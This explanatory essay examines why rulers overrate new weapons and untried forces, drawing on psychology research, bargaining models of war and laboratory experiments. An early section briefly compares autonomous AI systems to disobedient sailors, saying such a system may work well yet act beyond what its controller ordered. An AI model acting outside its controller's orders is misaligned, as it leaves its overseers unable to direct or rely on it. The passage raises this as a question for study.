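# Leaders' overconfidence in untested weapons, forces and AI systems

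## What leaders can misjudge about a new weapon or force

Overconfidence means having more confidence in a judgment than the evidence warrants. Historians and political scientists have long offered it as a cause of war, because a ruler who overestimates his chances will start fights that a better-informed ruler would avoid. A new weapon or an untried regiment makes the problem worse, because there is little record to check the ruler's hopes against. The same is true of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its makers have mostly observed in tests.

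In January 1917 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany approved unrestricted submarine warfare, after his naval staff promised that sinking merchant ships without warning would force Britain to make peace within months. That spring the submarines sank ships at about the rate the navy had forecast, but Britain fought on, and in April the United States entered the war against Germany. In October 1918 sailors of the German surface fleet refused to put to sea for a last battle, and within two weeks the Kaiser had lost his throne.

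A ruler in that position can misjudge three things. The first is technical reliability, or whether the weapon works as its designers intended. The second is coercive effect, or whether using the weapon makes the opponent give way. The navy was broadly right about the first but badly wrong about the second. The third is obedience, or whether a force does what its controller orders and stays within those orders. The controller is the person or small group whose orders the force ought to follow. The Kaiser's battleship crews disobeyed him, though his submarine crews did not.

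Evidence about one aspect of a new weapon or force can be nearly worthless for judging another. Engineers can learn a good deal about a torpedo on a test range, but those tests won't show how an enemy government will respond to it. A regiment's conduct on parade is a poor guide to what its soldiers will do when ordered to fire on their neighbours.

Of the things leaders can misjudge about a new weapon or force, only obedience concerns loyalty. A sailor can be disloyal to the Kaiser in a way that a torpedo cannot. An AI system that can act on its own resembles the sailor, since it may work superbly and still do something its controller never ordered. Whether people who control AI would repeat the mistakes of past rulers therefore depends on obedience, and a long list of rulers who misjudged their weapons does not answer that question.

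### Positive illusions

Most explanations of why leaders might be too optimistic start from *Illusion and Well-Being*, a review of psychological research by Taylor and Brown (1988). They argued that ordinary, healthy people hold positive illusions, which are inflated views of their own qualities, their control over events and their safety from risk. By "illusion" they meant a lasting error that leans in one direction.

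Most people rate themselves above average on many traits and abilities, including driving, and in one experiment students rated their own social manner more favourably than observers did. People think they have more control over dice when they throw the dice themselves. They also think they are more likely than their peers to earn a good salary and less likely to have a car accident. Two other findings in the review are closer to the situation of a ruler with an army. People see their own group as better than other groups even when almost nothing defines the group, and they overestimate their future performance more when the task matters more to them.

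Taylor and Brown claimed that these illusions are common and that they are good for people. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, concluded that the benefit to mental health "remains unproven". They also doubted that the flattering self-ratings were illusions, since students at elite universities may be right to think themselves better than most people. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that the effect persists when students compare themselves with others at the same university, and that it appears among hospital patients who compare themselves with people who have the same disease. In the last paper of the exchange, Block and Colvin (1994) wrote that the two readings could not be reconciled.

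Later evidence favors Taylor and Brown's view that the illusions are common. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. People typically rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above an average peer, which is a large effect for psychology, and there was little sign that contrary results had gone unpublished. However, the gap was smaller for abilities than for personality traits, and smaller among East Asians than among European-Americans. Rulers who rely on a weapon are judging abilities, so the overall figure probably overstates the case that they are overconfident.

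Chambers and Windschitl (2004) showed how above-average effects can arise from limits on how people process information, even without a wish to think well of themselves. A modest ruler with honest advisers could therefore still make the error, so curbing vanity and flattery may not be enough to prevent it.

The claim about health has weaker support. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples and found that people with unrealistically positive self-views tend to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. New acquaintances valued such people more highly, but people who had known them for a long time did not. Some of the measures are open to question, since the team counted narcissism and socially desirable answering as signs of an inflated self-view. According to a critical post on the blog Replication Index, the benefits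 are strong when people rate their own well-being but hard to find when those close to them rate it. People who exaggerate their talents may also exaggerate their happiness. A later paper that Dufner co-wrote, *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019), described earlier findings in the field as mixed and even contradictory.

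For the study of war, how common the illusions are matters more than whether they are healthy. But in their reply to Colvin and Block, Taylor and Brown conceded that the illusion of control is typically a mild distortion, in areas where people do have some control. Believing that an untried weapon will end a world war by summer is a much larger distortion. The psychology explains why a ruler's estimate might be too high, but it does not show that the error is big enough to start a war. The participants in these studies were also mostly students and other ordinary people, not heads of government.

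In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson extended the idea of positive illusions from ordinary people to leaders. He argued that these illusions led governments to overrate themselves and underrate their adversaries before the First World War and in Vietnam. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) distinguishes overconfidence from aggression and risk-taking, which look much like it from outside. An aggressive leader will attack whether or not he expects to win, and a risk-taker attacks knowing that the odds are poor. Only the overconfident leader has misjudged the odds. He attacks because he believes he will win, and he would hold back if he saw the odds correctly.

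Leaders may also feign confidence to raise morale or deter a rival, as Johnson and colleagues note. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, give a recent example. In early 2020 President Donald Trump assured Americans that COVID-19 was under control, but in March he privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing the danger down to avoid a panic. A leader's public confidence is therefore weak evidence of what the leader believes.

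Leaders may also see more clearly while making a decision than afterwards. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) put people in a frame of mind for either weighing a decision or carrying one out. Those weighing a decision saw more risk and thought less well of themselves. If this holds for governments, leaders' worst illusions would set in after they had given the orders. The finding would then do more to explain why leaders persist with a failing plan than why they adopt one.

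### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted them into three.

- Overestimation is thinking one will do better than one does. A general expects to take the enemy capital in a week and needs a year.
- Overplacement is thinking one is better than others when one is not. An admiral believes his gunners outshoot the enemy's, and they are equally good.
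- Overprecision is being too sure that one's judgments are right. A staff officer is 90% certain that the enemy has between 900 and 1,000 tanks, and the enemy has 1,600.

The three do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University eighteen trivia quizzes of ten questions each, ranging from easy to very hard, and paid them both for their scores and for accurate guesses about scores. After each quiz, before learning the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

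| Quiz | Average true score | Average estimate of own score | Error in own score | Error in placement against the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought that others had done better. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but thought they had done better than others. Eighteen rounds of feedback did not eliminate these errors.

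Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity either. A person who has just taken a quiz has a rough impression of how it went, and sensibly corrects that impression toward what she expected beforehand:

estimate = w × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (impression from taking the quiz)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less trustworthy. People know less about others than about themselves, so w is larger for others. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5 out of 10, and w is 0.2 for herself and 0.5 for everyone else. If the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 1, she estimates 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 for herself and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 for the others. She overestimates her own score but wrongly ranks herself below the others. If everyone scores 9 instead, she estimates 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score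 but wrongly ranks herself above them.

If two equally strong sides both expect to win a war, they are overplacing themselves, but people tend to do the opposite on hard tasks. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. By this logic, two governments that both recognised a war as very difficult should both be pessimistic about winning it, which complicates any simple account of how overconfidence leads to war.

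Technical reliability and obedience are not contests, though, because a torpedo can run straight or a regiment hold firm whatever the other side's do. The relevant errors here are overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy found overestimation when a task proved harder than people had expected. Before each quiz, when participants did not yet know how hard it would be, they predicted the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other person. The finding of overestimation is much more relevant to a ruler who underestimates how hard his project is than to one who knows.

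Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain why. Participants were on average 90.5% sure that a score lay within a given range, but it did so only 73.1% of the time. Scores fell within the range 55.1% of the time for predictions made before the quiz and 85.6% of the time for estimates made just after it. A leader with an untested weapon is like a participant who has not yet seen the questions. Moore and Bazerman think overprecision can be especially damaging in a leader, because someone who is already sure sees no need to consult advisers or experts.

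### Judging a forecast after the event

Calibration is the natural standard for judging whether a leader is overconfident. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. For example, about nine in ten of the statements that a well-calibrated adviser holds with 90% confidence should be true.

A perfectly calibrated adviser who is 90 percent confident in each of ten statements will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, if the statements are independent of one another. Ten statements are therefore too few to show that an adviser is overconfident. Researchers who have measured the calibration of security officials needed a great many judgments to do it.

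If a ruler puts his chance of victory at 70%, goes to war and loses, the defeat is a reason to suspect that he was overconfident, but it isn't proof. A well-calibrated ruler who fought ten such wars would expect to lose three. Suppose that his true chance of victory was either 70%, as he said, or 40%. An observer who first thought these equally likely should now think it two to one that he was overconfident, because defeat was twice as likely if his true chance was 40% (60% against 30%). A ruler who declared himself 99% certain is much easier to fault, since by his own estimate he had only a 1% chance of losing.

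Most rulers never state their confidence as a number and never fight the same war twice, so historians have to judge overconfidence from letters, minutes and outcomes. They can go wrong in two ways. The first is hindsight. Someone who knows that Britain held out in 1917 will quickly spot the warnings in the German files, and may overlook the tonnage tables that made success look likely. Had Britain asked for terms that summer, the same files would read as a record of nerve and careful planning. The economist Jason Collins observes in *Overconfidence* that stories of a downfall tend to blame overconfidence that nobody assessed beforehand. The second is mixing up different kinds of overconfidence, which Collins complains that these stories also do. Most drivers think they are better than average, but that does not show that a chief executive overestimated the returns from a merger.

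The other mistake is choosing famous failures as cases. Suppose a hundred rulers each stake a war on a new weapon, and each knows the chance of success is 70%. Thirty of them fail. A historian who writes a book about those thirty may conclude that confidence leads to ruin, although none of the hundred misjudged the odds. The book leaves out the seventy who won and any rulers who doubted their weapons and stayed at peace. Moore and Bazerman make a similar mistake when they say overconfidence played a key role in the sinking of the *Titanic*, the Vietnam War, the Chernobyl accident and the financial crisis of 2008. These are all disasters, so the list can't show how often equally confident people succeeded.

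Johnson partly avoids the problem by comparing his two wars with two crises that ended without war, Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962. He finds that weaker illusions may have left room for peace in those crises. The comparison is useful, but he knew how all four cases had ended when he judged how confident the leaders had been, and four cases cannot establish how often confident leaders fail.

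## Formal models of overconfidence, bargaining and desperate gambles

Case histories give little idea of how large an error must be before it causes a war, but a simple bargaining model from the political scientist James Fearon gives a numerical answer. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand to the division that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them.

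### The room for a deal

Suppose two rulers dispute a territory worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would cost each side 10. If each ruler puts his chance of winning at 0.5, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them. Any split that gives each ruler at least 40 therefore leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Such splits exist because a settlement saves the combined 20 that the rulers would spend on the war.

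If each puts his chance at 0.7, war is worth 60 to each. Together they now demand 120 from a territory worth 100, so no split will satisfy both. A deal exists only if

(100 × A's estimate − 10) + (100 × B's estimate − 10) ≤ 100,

which means that the two estimates must add up to no more than 1.2.

| A's estimate of winning | B's estimate of winning | Sum | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Is there a deal? |
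|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 60 | 60 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 80 | 30 | No |

Mutual optimism means that the two estimates add up to more than 1. A little of it doesn't prevent a deal here, because war is costly enough that both sides can still gain from settling. In the last row, B expects to lose and there is still no deal, so this kind of war can happen without both rulers expecting victory.

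The more war costs relative to the prize, the more overconfident two rulers can be and still find a deal that both prefer to war. In Fearon's example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 20, so a deal is possible until the rulers' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. If a new weapon convinces both rulers that war would cost them only 2 each, the limit falls to 1.04. A weapon that promises a quick victory with small losses is therefore dangerous because it both raises the ruler's estimate of winning and lowers the limit above which no deal is possible.

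Rulers can also end up at war without misjudging their chances. Fearon emphasizes cases in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain, for example because the other is growing stronger. The outbreak of war is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone was overconfident.

### Whether rational rulers can both be optimistic

Fearon considered three reasons why two rulers might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion might bias them, as when they believe their own propaganda about the courage of their soldiers. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions about what a new technology will do. Finally, each ruler might know things that the other does not.

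Fearon considers only the last of these, private information, fully rational. He relied on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. Private information alone does not explain a war, because the rulers could share what they know and settle, but Fearon argues that they have reasons to lie. A weak ruler gains by pretending to be strong, so nobody believes a strong ruler who claims to be strong. A ruler with a good plan of attack may also prefer to keep it secret.

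His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to nearly 150 percent. The Japanese army was relatively untested, and Japan's leaders knew much more than the Russians about how well it could fight, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so. Russia was therefore too confident about fighting an untested army that Japan's own leaders judged soberly.

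In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay took the argument about rationality further. They argued that two rational sides cannot both choose war because private information makes each optimistic. They illustrated this with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own, and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee.

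If Alice rolls a 4, she should refuse to bet, even though Bob's die is more likely to be lower than higher. Bob would turn down the bet with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and the best she can hope for is a tie. Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. Once both refuse with a 4, they should also refuse with a 5. That leaves only the sixes, and two sixes can only tie and cost both players the fee, so they never bet.

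In the general proof, all quantities are fractions of the prize, averaged over all the situations in which the two sides would go to war. The two sides' true chances of winning add to 1, and so do their shares under a peaceful settlement. Each side fights only if its chance of winning is at least its share plus its cost of war. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + the two sides' costs of war, which is impossible.

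The result holds even for leaders with some kinds of bias, such as a habit of ignoring unpleasant news. It can fail if a leader rules out the truth, for example by being certain that a faulty gun cannot jam. It can also fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that private information doesn't explain. Both exceptions matter for new weapons. When nobody has used a weapon in battle, two competent general staffs might share every test report and still disagree about what it will do.

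In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar object to the assumption in Fey and Ramsay's model that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate, because it lets one side force peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose war is worth 25 to each side and the settlement on the table gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The second side would do better by fighting, but in the model it has to take the 20.

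In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one ruler makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory is again worth 100, and war costs each side 10. The ruler who holds most of the territory makes the offer to a challenger whose army may be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Only the challenger knows which it is. A strong challenger will accept an offer of at least 60, and a weak one will accept at least 30.

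If the holder offers 60, she has peace and keeps 40. If she offers 30, she keeps 70 when the challenger is weak, but when he is strong they fight, and the war is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to her. If she thinks a weak and a strong challenger are equally likely, the low offer is worth 45 on average, so she makes it and accepts an even chance of war. The low offer is better for her whenever she thinks the chance of a strong challenger is below 60%.

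War breaks out in this model only when the holder is hopeful and the challenger is strong, which is what Slantchev and Tarar mean by mutual optimism. The holder puts her chances of winning at 0.45, and the strong challenger puts his at 0.7. These add up to 1.15, so there was a deal that both would have preferred to war, but they missed it because the holder held out for a better one.

Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models of this type because the holder cannot raise her offer after the challenger refuses it, even though she then knows he is strong and would like to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar replied that if she could always prevent a war by making another offer, she would never have to concede anything. They also showed that if the challenger's army could have three levels of strength instead of two, the holder can remain hopeful after a refusal and make another offer that is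 too low.

Slantchev and Tarar's argument fits real crises better, because a government usually cannot prevent an attack just by asking to keep talking. Fey and Ramsay's dice game still shows why a ruler should treat an opponent's willingness to fight as evidence about the opponent's strength. But their theorem does not rule out war when a ruler ignores that evidence because he is certain of his weapon. Determining how often mutual optimism precedes real wars requires statistical comparisons of many disputes.

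Fey and Ramsay have since studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) concluded that in such crises war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) gives an example with an unproven weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to have the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, and does not know which the other has. A country with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating a country with neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one with the defence. In all other pairings, the two sides are equally likely to win. Peace gives each side half the prize, and the cost of war is small.

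| What the country has | Chance of winning against a random opponent | Chance of winning against an opponent that will not attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 57% | 60% | Attack |
| Only the defence | 57% | 50% | Stay at peace |
| Neither | 37% | 50% | Stay at peace |

The ruler should base his decision on the third column, because his choice matters only when the opponent would otherwise stay at peace. If the opponent is going to attack anyway, there will be a war whatever the ruler chooses. Two countries that have only the defence both look optimistic in the second column, yet neither attacks.

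A ruler with the weapon attacks, and sometimes the country he attacks has gas masks. He then loses 70% of the time. He made no error of judgment, because he could not have known about the masks, but to a historian his defeat would look much like the result of overconfidence in a new weapon.

### When overconfidence pays

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler argued in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011) that overconfidence can survive natural selection, even if it leads to unnecessary fights, because it also stops people from giving up prizes they could have won. In their model, two contenders each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both suffer losses, and the stronger takes the prize. Each makes random errors in judging his rival's strength, and an overconfident contender also overrates his own.

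In the simplest version, overconfidence is an advantage when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the damage a contender suffers in a fight. Slightly more confidence changes a contender's decision in two equally common cases, assuming that his rivals are slightly overconfident too and that errors of a fixed size are equally likely in either direction. In the first case, he is weaker than his rival but thinks they are about equal. He now makes a claim, his rival fights him, and he suffers the damage without winning the prize. In the second, he is stronger but has overrated his rival. He now claims a prize he would have given up, and he wins it, though he has to fight for it half the time. Across the two cases, he gains one prize and suffers the damage of one and a half fights on average.

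In the same model, contenders become more overconfident as they become less certain of each other's strength, which would make untested weapons especially dangerous. However, Bas and Schub (2016) found that states tend to avoid wars with uncertain outcomes, according to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017).

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many actors that follow fixed rules. They divided a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states. Each state judged its own strength by multiplying its resources by a fixed confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 thought itself twice as strong as it was. At the start, the typical state was unbiased, and every state saw its rivals' strength correctly. In each round, states collected resources from their provinces and attacked the neighbour they were most likely to beat, if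 they put their chance of winning above 50%. Actual resources determined the odds of winning, and the winner took a province.

Over 200 runs, overconfident states came to dominate. In one typical run, the most successful strategy overestimated its resources about fourfold. Overconfident states lost many wars, but they fought more of them, and a few won several in a row and grew large. They were also more likely to attack a weak state that another neighbour was attacking at the same time. Extremely overconfident states did badly, however. When the team allowed states to attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states did best.

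This only weakly supports the idea that overconfidence is good for a ruler, because the simulation counts the states that survive, and many overconfident states were destroyed along the way. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that defensive alliances, which their model leaves out, could reduce the advantage. Both evolutionary models could explain why people might have inherited a tendency to overrate themselves. They do not show that this tendency caused any particular war, and Johnson and colleagues accept that it may no longer be beneficial.

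### Selection of the boldest

Leaders who act can be overconfident on average even if leaders in general are not. Suppose ten contenders each estimate the chance that the same new weapon would bring victory, and the true chance is 50%. Their estimates are independent and unbiased, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 65%, so the boldest contender will overestimate his chance by about 15 points.

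If a contender attacks only when he estimates his chance of success at 60% or more, a single contender would attack about 16% of the time. With ten contenders, there is an 82% chance that at least one will attack. An untested weapon makes this worse, because people with little evidence tend to disagree more. If the standard deviation of their estimates is 20 points instead of 10, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 31 points too high on average. The arithmetic is the same if the contenders are estimating whether a regiment will obey them.

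Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In it, any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, as when several scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Even if all of them mean well, someone will take the step too often, because the member who most overrates its value can act alone. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that members give weight to the others' judgment instead of acting only on their own. A ruler could do something similar by asking why nobody else with access to the same weapon has gone to war with it.

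The effect is smaller when contenders make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on one misleading test report, their estimates will be close together, and the boldest will be hardly more wrong than the rest. To distinguish selection from a shared bias, a researcher would need the estimates of those who held back. If all ten average 50%, selection explains the boldest contender's error, but if they average 65%, the whole group is overconfident. Historians seldom have such estimates, since a ruler who decides against a war has less reason to record the odds.

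### Gambling for resurrection

A leader may also start a war that he expects to lose. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection when he takes the long shot because he otherwise expects to lose office, freedom or life. George Downs and David Rocke (1994) analysed the problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens punish failed leaders to discourage reckless wars, but a leader who already expects punishment has little more to fear from another failure.

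Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance of keeping his throne if he makes peace. His generals propose an attack with a new weapon, and he correctly judges that it has a 20% chance of success. Victory would save his throne, and defeat would be no worse for him than being overthrown. Attacking therefore quadruples his chance of keeping his throne, but it may still be terrible for his country. If victory is worth 100 to the country and defeat is worth −100, the attack has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60.

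Fearon's bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each state as a single actor that bears the full burden of its wars. Fearon compared a leader with a taste for risk to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many such leaders had existed. But the ruler in this example picks the option that gives him the better chance of survival, and has no taste for risk.

His choice depends on what happens to leaders who give up. Suppose keeping the throne is worth 100 to him, a comfortable exile is worth 30, and execution is worth nothing. If he could go into exile after making peace, peace would be worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5. An attack that ends in execution if it fails is worth 20, so he would make peace.

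In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that wars can run long because rulers of partly repressive regimes expect severe punishment even after a modest defeat, which gives them reason to keep fighting for a large victory. He applied the argument to Germany in the First World War, and Germany's January 1917 decision to launch unrestricted submarine warfare may have been partly a gamble of this kind. In *Risky but Rational* (2009), Goemans and Fey describe war as an "institutionally induced gamble".

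An overconfident ruler and a desperate one may give the same order, so the order alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The best evidence is a private estimate of the odds that the ruler made before deciding. A ruler who writes in his diary that the attack will probably fail is gambling, while one who plans a victory parade is more likely to be overconfident.

The ruler's response to news can also show why he planned to attack. If he calls off the attack after learning that the weapon's true chance of success is 20%, he had been relying on a mistaken estimate. The desperate ruler in the example would still attack unless the chance fell below 5%, but a credible offer of safe exile might stop him. If leaders are gambling for resurrection, attacks should become more common as their personal danger grows, even when their confidence in the weapon does not increase.

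Both explanations can also apply to the same ruler. A ruler who badly needs a weapon to work has a motive to believe it will, and may convince himself that a 20% chance of success is 60%. His diary would then read like an overconfident ruler's, even though the danger to his throne caused his confidence. Records of what his advisers told him and when his estimate began to rise would help distinguish the two explanations.

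## Experiments and surveys on overconfidence

Laboratory researchers can record how confident people are before anyone knows the outcome, which historians can rarely do. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and another group of colleagues used this method to test whether people who overrate themselves are also the ones who start wars.

### A war over diamonds

Each of 200 players led an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before the game, they predicted where they would rank among the 200. The researchers had complete data for 186 players.

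A player who knows nothing about the others should expect to finish near the middle, at about 100th. The average prediction was 72.3 overall, 56.5 among men and 93.9 among women, so most of the overplacement came from the men. They might have been right to rank themselves higher if they were better at the game, but predicted rank had a slight negative correlation with actual rank.

Moore and Healy's participants did not overrate themselves relative to others in this way before taking their quizzes, perhaps because people taking a trivia quiz don't picture themselves outwitting an opponent, as people playing a wargame do. Planning a military campaign is more like playing a wargame than taking a quiz.

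Players who attacked had ranked themselves higher than players who did not. This finding matters most for the causes of war, but it is also the least certain. Its p-value was 0.049, barely below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If confidence had nothing to do with attacking, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in twenty. Johnson's team also examined sex and testosterone, and the more relationships a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass the threshold by chance. Five independent tests of effects that do not exist will produce at least one "significant" result 23% of the time.

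Worse, the difference disappeared when the team looked at men and women separately. Men were both more confident and more likely to attack, and those two facts alone can make attackers more confident on average. Suppose that 60 men and 40 women play, that half the men and a fifth of the women attack, and that confidence doesn't affect anyone's choice. The 30 men and 8 women who attack would have an average self-ranking of about 64, and the 30 men and 32 women who don't would average about 76. The attackers would rank themselves about 12 places higher only because a larger share of them are men. Likewise, testosterone was related to players' expectations overall but not among men alone or women alone.

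Splitting the players by sex also left fewer people in each comparison, so the team could have missed a modest real effect. The wargame is fair evidence that men overrated their chances in this contest, but very weak evidence that confidence led anyone to attack.

### Power and the feeling of control

Even a strong link between confidence and attacking would have been hard to interpret, because the players' confidence predated the game and the more confident players may have differed in other ways too. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving power to people chosen at random and checking whether their confidence rises. If it does, holding power may make rulers overconfident, even if they were realistic before.

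*Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2008; published in a journal in 2009) describes experiments on how power affects people's sense of control. In one, some participants recalled having power over another person, and others recalled someone having power over them. The experimenters then offered a prize for predicting the roll of a die and asked participants whether they wanted to roll it themselves. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with fewer than three-quarters of the other participants. In another experiment, participants who played managers felt more control over outcomes they could not affect than those who played subordinates.

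The team also found that powerful participants were more optimistic, had higher self-esteem and were readier to act, and that their feeling of control statistically accounted for these differences. A fourth experiment ruled out the possibility that power had merely put people in a good mood.

People lose nothing by rolling a die themselves, though, so some may choose to do it for fun, without believing that it improves the odds. The older research on which the die task draws is also open to doubt. Psychologists long held that letting people choose, for example between two identical lottery tickets, makes them feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this claim in 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants and found that choice rarely had that effect. Where it seemed to, some participants had already believed that the identical options were different. These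 results do not contradict the finding about power, but they suggest that illusions of control are harder to produce than Taylor and Brown's review implied. The manager experiment is better evidence for the effect of power, because the researchers asked participants about control directly.

In 2012 Fast and some of the same co-workers reported five further experiments, in which feeling powerful led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. In one task, participants could bet on their ability to answer extremely difficult questions they had not yet seen. Those who felt powerful were more inclined to bet, although they were unlikely to win. In three of the experiments the researchers made people feel powerful by asking them to recall having power, in another they assigned roles, and in the fifth they measured the power people had at work.

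People with power at work were no more overconfident than others when they were not thinking about their power. The effect of power also disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent in the area where they held power. If the same is true of rulers, power should do the most harm to those who also think they are gifted commanders. An adviser might then do more good by showing a ruler how little he understands about a new weapon than by telling him that the odds are bad.

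Later work on power gives mixed support. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, ran three studies of how well people think they understand things. These tested a related idea and did not repeat the betting task. In the first study, 163 people, nearly all students in Germany, imagined either choosing a flatmate from a pile of applications or desperately applying for a room in an unattractive flat. Some then rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday procedures, such as tying a tie or cooking pasta, and wrote explanations, which five judges rated on the same scale.

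Powerful participants rated their understanding of the procedures at 4.43 on average, and judges rated their explanations at 3.88. Powerless participants rated themselves at 4.24, and judges rated their explanations at 4.20. Power therefore seems to have added about half a point to the gap between what people thought they knew and what they could explain. More than half of that increase came from the powerful participants' explanations, which scored 0.32 lower, and the rest from their self-ratings, which were 0.19 higher. People who feel important may explain things less well simply because they put less effort into it. Körner and colleagues also hadn't planned this comparison with the judges' ratings in advance, which makes a chance result more likely.

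Their second study, with 202 people, used a stronger prompt to imagine having power and asked about zippers and flush toilets. Power had no effect on how far participants overestimated their understanding, possibly because the researchers offered vouchers for the best performance, which could have made powerful participants take more care. In the third study, people who generally felt powerful were no more prone to the illusion of understanding than people who did not. Only one comparison in the three studies therefore supports the claim that power causes overconfidence in general.

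The common method of making people feel powerful by prompting them with a memory or an idea is also open to doubt. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people prompted in this way became substantially better at golf and darts. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. A failed replication in darts does not refute a finding about betting, but if the same technique produces large effects that other laboratories cannot reproduce, the early results on overconfidence deserve less trust, even though there are many of them.

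Körner and colleagues cite work in which powerful people overestimated how accurately their subordinates had understood their feedback. A ruler who makes that error may be wrong about what his officers will do, even if they are all loyal and try to obey, because they have misunderstood his orders.

### Before and after the decision

A leader's confidence can change within a week, much faster than a country's power. Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney built a theory on such changes in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC to start a civil war. They wanted to explain why governments are so anxious about one another in peacetime but so often optimistic on the eve of war.

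Before people decide, they tend to be in a deliberative frame of mind and compare the costs and benefits of their options fairly evenly. After deciding, they switch to an implemental frame of mind and concentrate on carrying out their choice. They become less open to new information and readier to justify the choice, and they feel more in control and more hopeful of success. Johnson and Tierney draw on this psychology to argue that leaders who have made the switch see less room for a bargain and adopt overambitious war plans.

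This theory rests partly on Taylor and Gollwitzer's finding that people who are weighing a decision see more risk. They put some participants in a deliberative frame of mind by having them think through the pros and cons of a personal decision they had not yet made. They put others in an implemental one by having them plan the steps of a project they had already settled on. In an earlier experiment, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989) used a similar technique and then gave people a button and a light that came on whether or not they pressed the button. When the light came on often, people in the implemental frame of mind thought they had more control over it than people in the deliberative one did. The frame of mind had therefore carried over to a task unrelated to their personal plans.

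Robert Knox and James Inkster (1968) asked some bettors at a racetrack about their horse's chances just before they placed a two-dollar bet, and asked others just after. Those who had already bet were more confident. No news about the horses had arrived in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is that committing to a bet raised their confidence.

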